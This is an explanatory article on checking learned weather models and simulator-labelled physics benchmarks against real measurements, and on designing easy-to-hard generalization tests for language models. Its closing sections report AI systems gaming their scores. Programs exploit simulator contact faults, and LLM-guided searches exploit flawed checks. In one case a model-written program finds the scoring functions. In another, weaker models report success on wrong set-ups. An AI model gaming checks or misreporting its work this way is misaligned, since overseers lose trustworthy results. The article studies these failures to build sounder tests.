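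Aurora's lead was much smaller in that July's heat wave in south-eastern Europe. For early afternoon temperatures up to two days ahead, it was barely more accurate than ECMWF's simulator. On the day of the Skyros reading, both forecasts were too cool along the southern coasts, and their errors had nearly the same geographical pattern as ERA5's. Aurora's pattern could have come from its training data or from the analysis it started from. In either case, a test against ERA5 would have hidden most of the error.

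### An early call for such tests

In *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), of the forecasting company Excarta, were among the first to argue that learned models needed to be tested against measurements. They compared training on ERA5 to training a robot in simulation, where engineers know that good results may not carry over to the real machine. They compiled more than 700 million surface readings from 2020 and used them to test a version of FourCastNet, an early learned model from Nvidia.

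Ramavajjala and Mitra scored forecasts from FourCastNet and ECMWF's simulator against ERA5 and against weather station measurements. FourCastNet clearly did better against ERA5, but the two were almost identical against the stations in every region for forecasts up to 48 hours ahead.

However, the two tests differed in their starting data as well as in what the forecasts were checked against. FourCastNet started from ERA5 itself in the test against ERA5. In the test against stations, they started it from a coarser version of ERA5, with a 63 km grid, to imitate the poorer data available to a working forecaster. They noticed that this alone made its forecasts worse. Local differences between stations and grid cells would also have made any remaining lead harder to detect. The experiment showed that a win against ERA5 didn't guarantee a win in practice, but it couldn't show how much of the original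 win came from ERA5's errors.

### When the reference reverses the verdict

ECMWF scores its forecasts against both analyses and measurements. In *AIFS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) used both to compare the centre's learned model, AIFS, with the simulator on forecasts from 2022. AIFS's errors were about 10% smaller than the simulator's through most of the lower atmosphere, whichever reference they used.

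The two references gave different results for temperature at 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 km up. North of the tropics, AIFS did worse than the simulator when checked against analyses but better when checked against balloon measurements. The choice of reference also affected the results for some one-day forecasts. AIFS looked worse at predicting winds about 1.5 km up when Lang and colleagues used analyses, but not when they used balloon measurements.

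Their suggested explanation is that for a day or so, the simulator's forecasts share errors with ECMWF's analyses, which the same simulator helped to produce. Here is how that could reverse a ranking, with invented numbers:

| | Error against the true value | Error against the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | +0.5 | 0 |
| Simulator's one-day forecast | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Learned model's one-day forecast | +0.2 | −0.3 |

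The simulator appears three times as accurate as the learned model, but its true error is three times the learned model's. Measurements from a weather balloon would show this because they don't share the simulator's warm bias.

The reversal could also arise because the two scores cover different places. Balloons go up mostly from land, while an analysis also covers the oceans, so AIFS could be better over land and worse over the sea. Ruling this out would require scoring the forecasts against the analysis only at the times and places of the balloon readings, and Lang and colleagues don't report such a score.

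The 2025 update to AIFS beats the simulator on 100-hectopascal temperature when scored against analyses as well. Moldovan and colleagues attribute this to a change in training. AIFS's training weights each level of the atmosphere in proportion to its air pressure, so errors high up count for little. The update set a minimum weight, which doubled the weight at 100 hectopascals from 0.1 to 0.2. The new result is for the Northern Hemisphere in 2023, and the paper doesn't give the matching comparison with balloons. It does show that part of the old deficit against analyses came from fitting them poorly, which more weight in training could fix.

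Moldovan and colleagues tested the update's near-ground forecasts against weather station measurements. Temperature and wind forecasts were better than the previous version's. Rainfall forecasts, scored by comparing 24-hour totals with rain gauges, were about as accurate as simulator forecasts made a day closer to the event. But AIFS still forecast too few falls of more than 10 millimetres, and did worse than the simulator on them. It also predicted too many half-cloudy skies and too few clear or completely overcast ones, as expected from a model trained on squared error.

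### Do learned models fail on record-breaking weather?

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of where learned models fail because, at least locally, it lies outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, a single run of its simulator. The simulator was better on record heat, cold and wind. According to the summary in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that such models are structurally limited in how well they can extrapolate to unprecedented conditions.

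Two groups dispute that conclusion, arguing that training on squared error made the three learned models forecast something close to an average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect average scores badly if it is checked only on days that turned out to be extreme.

Suppose the record for a town is 40°C and, on the evidence available today, the temperature three days from now follows a bell curve centred on 38 with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of breaking the record is 16%, and the average temperature if it is broken is 41.0. A perfect forecast of the average is always 38, so it never predicts a record and is 3.0 degrees too low on average when the record is broken. On days above 42°C, it is 4.7 degrees too low on average. Even a perfect forecast of the average therefore has an error that grows with the margin of the record, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues found.

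*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single simulator run doesn't shrink towards the average in this way, so comparing the two is unfair. This is correct when comparing how often each predicts a record. In the example, a single run drawn at random from the bell curve would exceed 40°C 16% of the time, which is the correct frequency.

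It doesn't explain why the single run would be closer to the temperature on record days. A random draw is no more likely to be high on days that break the record, so it would still average 38 on those days. Its typical error would be 3.8 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the average forecast. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's high-resolution run was above the average of its ensemble in more than 80% of record heat cases, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time, so the run must have had some other advantage. It used a finer grid than the ensemble, and the ensemble tended to be too cool. The analysis that supplied the "correct" temperatures also came from the same high-resolution system.

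Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020, and their results suggest that the choice of analysis mattered a great deal. In two-day forecasts of record heat and cold, all three learned models had smaller errors than the high-resolution run when the researchers measured errors against ERA5. When they used ECMWF's operational analysis instead, the high-resolution run had the smallest errors. The forecasts and selected events were the same in both cases. For record winds, the high-resolution run was more accurate under every combination of references, so Zhang and colleagues' finding is better supported for wind.

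### Testing probabilities instead

One way to avoid the problem with averages is to compare ensembles, which give a probability that a record will be broken. Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above ERA5's maximum for 1979–2017 at the same grid cell, month and hour.

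They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The average includes the days without a record, so a model can't do well simply by predicting records all the time.

Both learned ensembles did better than ECMWF's ensemble at every forecast length up to five days when checked against the operational analysis. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London in July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts made just 12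 hours ahead.

Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version of ECMWF's. They fitted the correction separately for each grid cell, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This improved the Brier score for records by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain. So a fair part of the learned ensembles' advantage came from fixing errors that a few fitted coefficients per cell could also fix. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ensembles, but only because it predicted too many. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as it forecast, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2.

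### Which temperatures were records?

Wessel and colleagues then repeated the test with ERA5 as the reference, and the results changed. One reason is that ERA5 and the operational analysis differ on when records fell. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record heat cases, each a single grid cell at a single time, and the operational analysis contains 795,818. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, or 29% of all the cases that appear in at least one.

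This exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, since many of the mismatched cases are close together in place and time. The comparison also uses ERA5's history to set the thresholds for both datasets, because the operational analysis has no equally long history. If a mountain cell is always a degree warmer in the operational analysis than in ERA5, it will break ERA5's records on days that weren't exceptional. The operational analysis does have many more records in mountains and along coasts, where its finer grid can represent more detail.

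Models did best against the kind of data that they had learned from most recently.

| Model | Last trained on | Record heat, scored against the operational analysis | Record heat, scored against ERA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, 2022 | operational analysis | clearly better than ECMWF's ensemble | better on some measures, worse on others |
| GenCast, 2020 | ERA5 | worst of all the models | clearly better than ECMWF's ensemble |

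GenCast and WeatherGen are two versions of the same model, so their design can't explain the reversal, but the years and the starting data differ. Most of the two newer models' losses against ERA5 came from records that only the operational analysis contains. The models gave these cases high probabilities, which counted as successes against the operational analysis and as false alarms against ERA5.

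Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing the reference altered the results even more for ordinary temperature forecasts two days ahead. All four learned ensembles they tested beat ECMWF's when ERA5 was the reference. Against the operational analysis, the three trained only on ERA5 had errors 43% to 61% larger than the ECMWF ensemble's. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, was the only one fine-tuned on operational analyses, and its errors were 31% smaller than the ECMWF ensemble's.

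Most studies score each learned model against the dataset it was trained on. The stated reason is that this is fairer to the model, but these results show how much it can overstate the model's accuracy.

Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 stations. They compared each station with its own history, because a station warmer than its grid cell would otherwise seem to break records every summer. For each station, they used the forecast from the nearest land cell, and they left out stations more than 30 km from any land cell.

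The learned ensembles again beat ECMWF's, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The results at the two times differ because all the forecasts started at midnight in London, so the 72-hour forecasts mostly test nights and the 84-hour forecasts mostly test days.

All the systems missed far more records at stations than in the analysis. Around half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's. Part of the increase arises because stations measure single points while forecasts cover grid cells, but people also experience the weather at a single point. Someone who read only the scores against the analysis would think that the learned ensembles rarely miss a record.

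Wessel and colleagues also tried to correct the scores for errors in the reference. They treated one dataset as the truth and the other as a version of it with some records misclassified, then calculated what the score against the truth would have been. The learned ensembles scored better whichever dataset they treated as the truth. This is weaker evidence than the station measurements, because the correction would not remove an error that both datasets share.

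### What the record scores leave open

A model can score better at forecasting records without forecasting better on the days when records are broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues split the score into contributions from days with and without a record. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over ECMWF's ensemble came from days without a record. It raised fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record was broken. For the other three learned ensembles, days without a record accounted for 54–58% of the improvement.

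The same caution applies to their most striking result, which concerns heat records broken by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum. On these, the learned ensembles scored 55–62% better than ECMWF's two days ahead, a larger lead than on ordinary records. But only 28 cases in 2022 were that extreme, and ECMWF's ensemble had forecast eight times as many as occurred. Three of the four learned ensembles did worse than ECMWF's on those 28 cases and scored better overall only because they raised fewer false alarms. ECMWF's simulator also has a slightly different climate from ERA5, which was used to set the thresholds, and this may have worsened its scores.

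Results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles scored 16–19% better on record winds than ECMWF's forecasts, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. For more extreme winds ten days ahead, only one of the four kept its lead. Neither group checked its forecasts of record winds against station measurements.

For heat, the evidence doesn't support the claim that learned models generally fail when temperatures exceed the local record. It is less clear that they have learned to extrapolate, because a model trained on the whole globe has learned from temperatures in Madrid that have never occurred in London. Wessel and colleagues say a better test would be to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

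### Storms and other dangerous weather

Lang and colleagues compared AIFS and ECMWF's simulator against records of cyclones from 2022 and 2023. AIFS predicted the storms' positions much more accurately, mainly because the simulator moved storms too slowly. But AIFS made larger errors in pressure and wind, and its storms were too weak. The researchers attribute this to smoothing in AIFS's forecasts and to its labels, in which storms are also too weak.

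Training on measurements can help here. In the US National Hurricane Center's verification of the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's cyclone model slightly beat the official track forecasts for Atlantic storms from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Those forecasts are hard to beat because they are written by human experts who can consult many models. But DeepMind trained its model on both analyses and records of past storms, so its success doesn't show that labels from a simulator would have been enough.

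In *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of dangerous weather from 2020 to 2024, including heat waves, severe freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, 98 tropical cyclones that reached land, and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring floods. They use hourly station temperatures for the heat waves and freezes, and reports of hail, tornadoes and damaging winds for the thunderstorms. For the cyclones, they take three-hourly positions from an international archive and estimate the time and place of landfall by drawing a straight line between the last position at sea and the first on land.

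Checks against measurements also cover conditions that matter to people in the affected area, such as night-time temperatures in a heat wave, when people need cool nights to recover. In the deadly 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, AIFS was the only learned model to predict the peak temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution run at every forecast length. None of the learned models did better than that run on night-time temperatures. All the models, including the simulator, struggled to predict many days ahead how cold the severe freezes would be.

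For cyclones in the Western Hemisphere, the learned models mostly beat the high-resolution run at predicting pressure at landfall, although they did worse at longer range. In the Eastern Hemisphere, they all did worse than the high-resolution run at predicting wind speed at landfall. Neither kind of model was consistently better at predicting where and when storms would reach land.

A test made up only of disasters would favour a model that predicts disasters too often. McGovern and colleagues therefore added less extreme days for heat, cold and thunderstorms. The learned models beat the high-resolution run on the less extreme temperatures, but generally predicted too much severe weather on the marginal thunderstorm days. The benchmark includes only cyclones that reached land, so it can't measure false alarms for cyclones.

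Even this benchmark relies on ERA5 for atmospheric rivers. Only the United States has public radar rainfall data that are complete and reliable enough, and satellite estimates for the rest of the world don't match the times of the forecasts. The test for atmospheric rivers therefore measures how well a model reproduces ERA5's moisture and winds, so the learned models' good results on it are weaker evidence than their results on heat waves.

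### Where there are few measurements

Weather stations are concentrated in rich and densely populated places. The eastern United States, western and southern Europe and Japan have many, while South America, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau have very few. An average over all stations therefore mostly reflects accuracy in the regions with many stations. For this reason, Ramavajjala and Mitra reported their results by region. They found that ERA5's own errors in temperature and humidity were larger in Asia and the global South.

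Jin and colleagues found that ERA5 often matched station readings more closely where stations were dense. Tests against stations therefore mostly check a model in the places where its training labels were most accurate.

Many of the stations used to test forecasts, including the 5,778 in Wessel and colleagues' comparison, also supply data to the analyses. A three-day forecast starts before the reading that will test it is taken, so that reading can't influence the forecast. But each forecast starts from an analysis that the station has just helped to correct, and the model's training labels contain years of corrections from the same station. The model's errors there are therefore probably smaller than at a similar place without a thermometer.

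Jin and colleagues came close to testing this with a second, denser collection of more than 40,000 stations that report temperature every hour. Many belong to volunteer networks, and ECMWF probably doesn't use most of them in its analyses. Aurora still had smaller temperature errors than ECMWF's simulator at every forecast length, so its lead didn't depend on stations whose measurements were used to make the labels. All the forecasts had noticeably larger errors than in the first collection. Some of the increase comes from cheaper, worse-placed instruments, and some may come from weaker forecasts in places the analyses cover poorly. The extra stations are mostly in the United States and Europe, so they can't show how large the errors are in the Andes or central Africa.

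## Building an easy-to-hard test on simulator labels

Researchers can use a simulator to test whether a model trained only on mechanics problems that people can solve will also solve problems that people can't. The simulator supplies answers to the hard problems, and the researchers have to design the test so that errors in those answers don't determine the result.

### Choosing and labelling the cases

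Researchers should start with a domain where someone has already measured the label error or where they can measure it themselves. Linked blocks and pulleys are a good choice, because anyone with a workshop can build a few of the simulated systems and film them. Small molecules also work, because chemists can compare DFT with more accurate calculations. For weather, researchers can often use measurements instead of simulator labels.

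The line between easy and hard should depend on what experts can check. To find it, several experts can solve a sample of problems without a simulator, and their answers can be compared with exact solutions or measurements. This is more direct than using school grade or the number of reasoning steps, which are convenient measures but don't indicate whether an expert would notice a wrong answer. If the experts are right on 98% of problems with two linked blocks, 85% with four and 30% with eight, problems with two blocks could form the easy side and problems with eight or more the hard side. Leaving out those in between makes the result easier to interpret. An untrained model should also be tested on the hard problems, to confirm that they are hard for models too.

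The researchers then train the model on the easy problems, using labels that experts have checked. Ansh recommends keeping the correct answers for the tested domain out of training and otherwise allowing any method that improves performance. The researchers should also test the same model untrained, and again after training it on simulator labels for other hard problems. They need these scores to calculate performance gap recovered, though the score after simulator training isn't a true ceiling.

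To label the hard problems, the researchers can run the simulator on each one, rerun it with half the time step to estimate the numerical error, and drop problems where the error is too large. They should report how many they dropped, because the dropped problems will often be the hardest.

The researchers also need measurements of some hard cases to detect model-form error. They can use half of the measurements to estimate the label error and keep the other half for a final comparison with the model. Fifty measurements are enough to estimate the typical label error to within about 10% of its size. Adjusting the simulator to fit the second half would make the labels look better than they are in the final comparison.

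### Setting the tolerance

For numerical answers, the researchers have to decide how close to the label counts as correct. If the tolerance is as small as the typical label error, they will mark many correct answers wrong. When label errors follow a bell curve, a flawless model's answer falls within one typical label error of the label in 68% of cases, within two in 95%, and within three in 99.7%. With a typical label error of 2% and a tolerance of 5%, they would mark a flawless model wrong on only about one problem in 80.

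A wide tolerance, on the other hand, can let a model pass with the wrong physics. When a block slides down a movable wedge, a model might treat the two as a single body and get an answer that is only 4% off. If mistakes like this produce errors no larger than the label error, no tolerance will separate good answers from bad ones. The researchers could then ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the block moves faster than 5 metres per second, and ask it only when the simulator's answer is far from 5.

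A purely relative tolerance also fails when the correct answer is zero, since 5% of zero is zero. Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMent*, a benchmark in which language models do experiments inside the MuJoCo physics simulator, therefore accept an answer if

|answer − label| ≤ ε + 0.05 × |label|,

where ε is a small fixed amount in the units of the question. They also found that the marking program made mistakes of its own. It had failed 150 answers, spread over 33 of the 105 scenes, that were correct apart from things like rounding or writing "2" for "object_2". Researchers should correct mistakes of this kind before they attribute a disagreement to either the model or the simulator.

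### When harder cases have worse labels

The main difficulty with this design is that developers usually test a simulator on cases people can check. The hard cases are the ones people can't check, so the simulator may be least tested where researchers need its labels. In chemistry, for example, CCSD(T) had a long record of success on small molecules before anyone found that it disagreed with diffusion Monte Carlo on large ones.

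The steel bar in a draught shows how this affects a score. The simulator leaves out the draught and uses a cooling rate of 1, while the real bar cools at a rate of 1.1. The hard cases are the later times.

| Time | Distance from the label to the true value | Flawless model, 5% tolerance | Model that leaves out the draught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5% | passes | passes |
| 30 minutes | 4.9% | passes | passes |
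| 1 hour | 9.5% | fails | passes |
| 2 hours | 18% | fails | passes |

If the researchers measured the label error only at 15 minutes, a 5% tolerance would look generous. They would conclude that the flawless model failed to generalize to later times and that the model with the wrong physics succeeded. The choice of easy labels makes this worse, because a model trained on measurements would learn the rate of 1.1 and fail the hard cases, while a model trained on the simulator's easy labels would learn the rate of 1 and pass them.

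A problem can be hard for people without being hard for a simulator. Adding blocks and pulleys makes the algebra much longer, but the simulator still solves the same kind of equations, and its label error may hardly change. Collisions are harder to simulate accurately because the simulator has to approximate a contact that lasts a few milliseconds, and long predictions of chaotic motion are harder still. It therefore makes sense to increase the difficulty by adding linked bodies and to avoid collisions and chaos.

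This is still an assumption, and the researchers have to test it. They could build systems with two, four and six blocks and check that the label error stays near 2%. Even if it does, each pulley adds a little friction that the simulator may leave out, and this could add up over ten pulleys. A few measurements at the hard end are therefore more informative than hundreds at the easy end, although a very small number is weak evidence. If the labels for five large systems are all within tolerance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With thirty systems and no failures, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

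A model that passes a test designed this way can handle longer problems of a familiar kind, but it may still fail when the physics is new.

### Sim2Reason

Sim2Reason (Prabhudesai and colleagues, April 2026) is probably the closest project to this design. It used reinforcement learning to train language models on questions whose answers came from the MuJoCo simulator. The model writes several answers to each question and earns a reward for each one within 5% of the simulator's value, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Most of the models were trained on about 6,400 questions.

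Prabhudesai and colleagues filtered the questions in two ways. The first filter removed unstable parts of a simulation, such as when a block hits a pulley or falls off a plane. A program compared each body's acceleration with its average over a short window, and discarded the rest of the simulation if a value was five or more standard deviations from that average. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes the kind of motion that a simulator is most likely to get wrong.

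The second filter removed questions whose answers stayed the same when the scene was simplified. To find them, the researchers took out one part of a scene at a time, or replaced a moving joint with a rigid one, and ran the simulation again. This filter made a large difference for the smallest model, which solved 5.7% of the olympiad problems before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones.

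The answers to the 77 olympiad problems don't come from MuJoCo, so a model can't gain anything on them by learning the simulator's faults.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.7% | 13.2% | 7.5 | about 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% | 4.3 | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% | 4.4 | about 3 |
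| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% | 5.4 | about 4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (half as much training) | 35.6% | 40.0% | 4.4 | about 3 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5 to 10 points, but these figures range from 4.3 to 7.5. A gain of five points, or about four problems, could be luck. For instance, if a model solved eight problems it had previously missed but missed four it had previously solved, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. All five models improved, which is reassuring, but their results aren't independent because they faced the same 77 problems and trained on the same kind of questions. The 32-billion-parameter model also rose from 34.4% to 52.3% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, a gain that is much harder to attribute to luck.

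It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning physics. Training the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems, with no simulator involved, raised its olympiad score to 10.0%, a gain more than half as large as the one from the simulated questions. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved by 4.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on mechanics. The models therefore probably learned some general skills, such as working through more steps and making fewer arithmetic mistakes. The training method also mattered. When Prabhudesai and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate stronger models' solutions, its olympiad score fell by 3.9 points.

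Experts can check every olympiad answer, so Sim2Reason isn't yet a test beyond human ability. Prabhudesai and colleagues also didn't train only on easy scenes and then test on harder ones. On a separate physics benchmark sorted by level, the gains were 2.8 points for high-school problems, 1.1 for high-school olympiad, 0.5 for undergraduate and 5.6 for postgraduate, so they didn't rise or fall steadily with difficulty.

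The olympiad answers are exact solutions for ideal strings and frictionless surfaces, so they aren't measurements either. A model that does well on them has learned to solve the idealised equations, but its answers could still be wrong for real blocks. The 5% tolerance is meant to cover numerical approximation in MuJoCo, and the paper doesn't compare the simulator with real apparatus.

Even so, one of its results supports using simulator labels for testing. Across the models, scores on the simulated questions and the olympiad problems had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the models ranked in roughly the same order under the simulator's labels as under the human answer key. The same question generator could supply a real easy-to-hard test. Researchers could train a model on scenes with two or three parts, test it on scenes with ten, and build a few dozen of the large scenes to check the labels.

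### Settling disagreements with a finer reference

Some of the model's test answers will differ from the simulator's. A finer reference can settle these disagreements, and it only needs to be run on a sample of them.

Suppose the test has 2,000 yes-or-no cases, and the student (the model trained on easy cases) disagrees with the simulator on 400 of them. The researchers run the finer reference on 100 randomly chosen disagreements and 100 randomly chosen agreements.

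| | Cases | Checked | Finding | Estimate for all the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and simulator disagree | 400 | 100 | student right in 30 | student right in 120, simulator right in 280 |
| Student and simulator agree | 1,600 | 100 | both wrong in 4 | both right in 1,536, both wrong in 64 |

The estimated accuracies are

student: (1,536 + 120) / 2,000 = 82.8%,

simulator: (1,536 + 280) / 2,000 = 90.8%.

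The student's score against the simulator was 80%, close to its estimated accuracy of 83%. This is partly a coincidence, because the score wrongly counted 120 cases against the student and 64 in its favour, and these errors nearly cancelled.

The estimates depend on which cases happened to be in the samples. Disagreements make up 0.2 of the test and agreements 0.8, so the standard error of either accuracy is

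√(0.2² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.8² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) = 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. With the usual margin of two standard errors, the student's accuracy is between about 79% and 86%, and the simulator's is between about 87% and 94%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the agreements, even though the reference found only four mistakes there, because each checked agreement stands for 16 cases and each checked disagreement for only four.

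If the researchers only want to know which of the two is more accurate, they can ignore the agreements. When both are right or both are wrong, the case adds the same amount to each accuracy and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The simulator's lead is

(280 − 120) / 2,000 = 8 percentage points,

whatever the checks on the agreements found. The student would be the better of the two if it were right in more than half of the disagreements. It was right in 30 of 100, and if the two were really equal, a result that low would occur only about 4 times in 100,000. Spending all 200 checks on disagreements would reduce the standard error of the lead from 1.8 points to 1.3. If the researchers had instead checked 200 cases chosen at random from the whole test, only about 40 would have been disagreements, and the standard error would have been 3.1 points.

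In the checks, the simulator was wrong in about 184 cases, and the student was right in about 120 of those. The student was still less accurate overall because it made about 280 mistakes that the simulator didn't. Someone using both could run the finer reference only where the two disagree, which would find those 120 or so simulator mistakes while checking only a fifth of the cases.

The finer reference will make some mistakes, and these matter most among the agreements. If it is wrong in 2% of cases at random, about half of the four apparent mistakes there are its own. Correcting for this raises the student's accuracy to about 84% and the simulator's to about 92.5%, which widens the simulator's lead only from 8 points to 8.3. It is more serious if the reference shares an approximation with the simulator, because it will then tend to agree with the simulator even when the student is right.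 The hard cases with measurements are the best protection against this. The researchers should also fix the reference's settings before they see the disagreements, and whoever interprets its output shouldn't know which answer came from the student.

When two numerical answers disagree, both can be wrong. Those cases cancel too, so the comparison still works, but the researchers have to count three outcomes for the disagreements instead of two.

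### When a model exploits the simulator's faults

In the tests described so far, researchers choose every case and the model only predicts an answer. Some tests also let the model choose what to simulate, for example by designing a structure or controlling a robot, and score it by the simulator's estimate of how well the structure or robot performs. The model can then get a high score by finding cases that the simulator gets wrong.

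Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe an example that they could check on real hardware. They built a four-legged robot and a matching MuJoCo simulation, and used reinforcement learning to train programs to walk in the simulation. In early experiments, a program learned to move the simulated robot forward by jerking its legs very quickly. This earned a high reward, but the real robot couldn't move that way. The simulation had mishandled contact between the feet and the floor. The team changed the settings for how soft and springy a contact is, then sent rapid commands to the simulated motors to check that the robot no longer slid along the ground.

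They later trained 2,304 walking programs in simulation and tried ten of them on the real robot for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, so the simulation was good enough to be useful. But the program that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot, so relying on the simulator to choose the best one would have led to the wrong choice. Some of this reordering may be chance, because the robot sometimes became tangled in its cable.

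MuJoCo's contact model has led to other surprises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a hide-and-seek game in which learning programs forced ramps through the wall by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, so that their opponents couldn't use the ramps. The opponents learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulation let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

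Language models do the same when they search for designs. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for better-shaped solar collectors. The first runs produced extremely high scores, but the designs included tiers that floated in the air, and some exploited the way the optics simulator divided light into pieces. The researchers examined the designs, patched the simulator or the scoring, and searched again. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in pure mathematics, where the search system exploited checks that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

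Random errors in a simulator can mislead a search even when the simulator has no dramatic fault. These errors average out when a model learns from many labels, but a search for the best score favours designs whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a model tries 1,000 designs that all have a true performance of 10, and the simulator's random errors have a typical size of 1. The highest-scoring design will appear to reach about 13.2.

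The remedy is to check the winning designs with something other than the simulator used in the search. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a language model redesigned a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, by changing about 1,650 values over at most fifteen simulations. The redesign lowered the quantity being minimised by a third, and the gain persisted in an independent, more detailed simulation. A person still had to set up the simulations, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

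Models that only predict answers can't search for a simulator's faults in this way, but Sim2Reason's reward would still favour answers that reproduce any MuJoCo error larger than 5%.

### When a model runs the simulator itself

A model that can run the simulator can simulate the hard case, read off the label and get a perfect score without generalizing. Researchers could easily mistake that score for easy-to-hard generalization.

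Access to a simulator doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because running one well takes some skill. In *PhysMent*, Chan and colleagues gave seven language models 26 tools for working with MuJoCo scenes, including tools to apply forces, advance time and read positions. MuJoCo also supplied the correct answers. Scores ranged from 25% to 67%, depending on the model and the number of rounds of tool use allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.5% with five rounds to 66.7% with twenty, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 50% throughout. Common failures included submitting an answer too early and not running the simulation for long enough. *PhysMent* is designed to measure this kind of experimental skill, and its scores would be little evidence of whether a model had learned to predict the motion.

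Other researchers found similar weaknesses. Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried having language models write simulations to solve problems, but the code often failed to run or got the physics wrong. Memery and Subr found in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) that models reason poorly from a simulator's raw output, which is mostly long lists of numbers, and do better when a program first translates it into events such as a bounce. These weaknesses are likely to shrink as models improve, so they are a poor safeguard for a test.

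The simplest precaution is to give the model no access to the simulator, other software or the internet during the test. If the model needs to write and run code, the researchers should record everything it runs and block its access to the scoring program. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which a program written by a language model found the scoring functions and used them to choose its answer.

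Researchers can also add a few unscored cases where the simulator is inaccurate, to check whether the model ran it. For the small steel bar, the simulator gives 0.344 with steps of 0.125 hours, while the exact solution of its equation is 0.368. Training only on accurate easy labels wouldn't teach a model to answer 0.344, so a model that reproduces the simulator's errors on several such cases has probably run the same program or copied its output. This check wouldn't detect a model that wrote its own, more accurate simulator.

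Whether writing a simulator counts as cheating depends on the claim being tested. An engineer who wants correct answers may not care how the model gets them. But if researchers claim that training on easy problems taught the model to solve hard ones, they should give the untrained model the same tools and count only the difference between the two scores.
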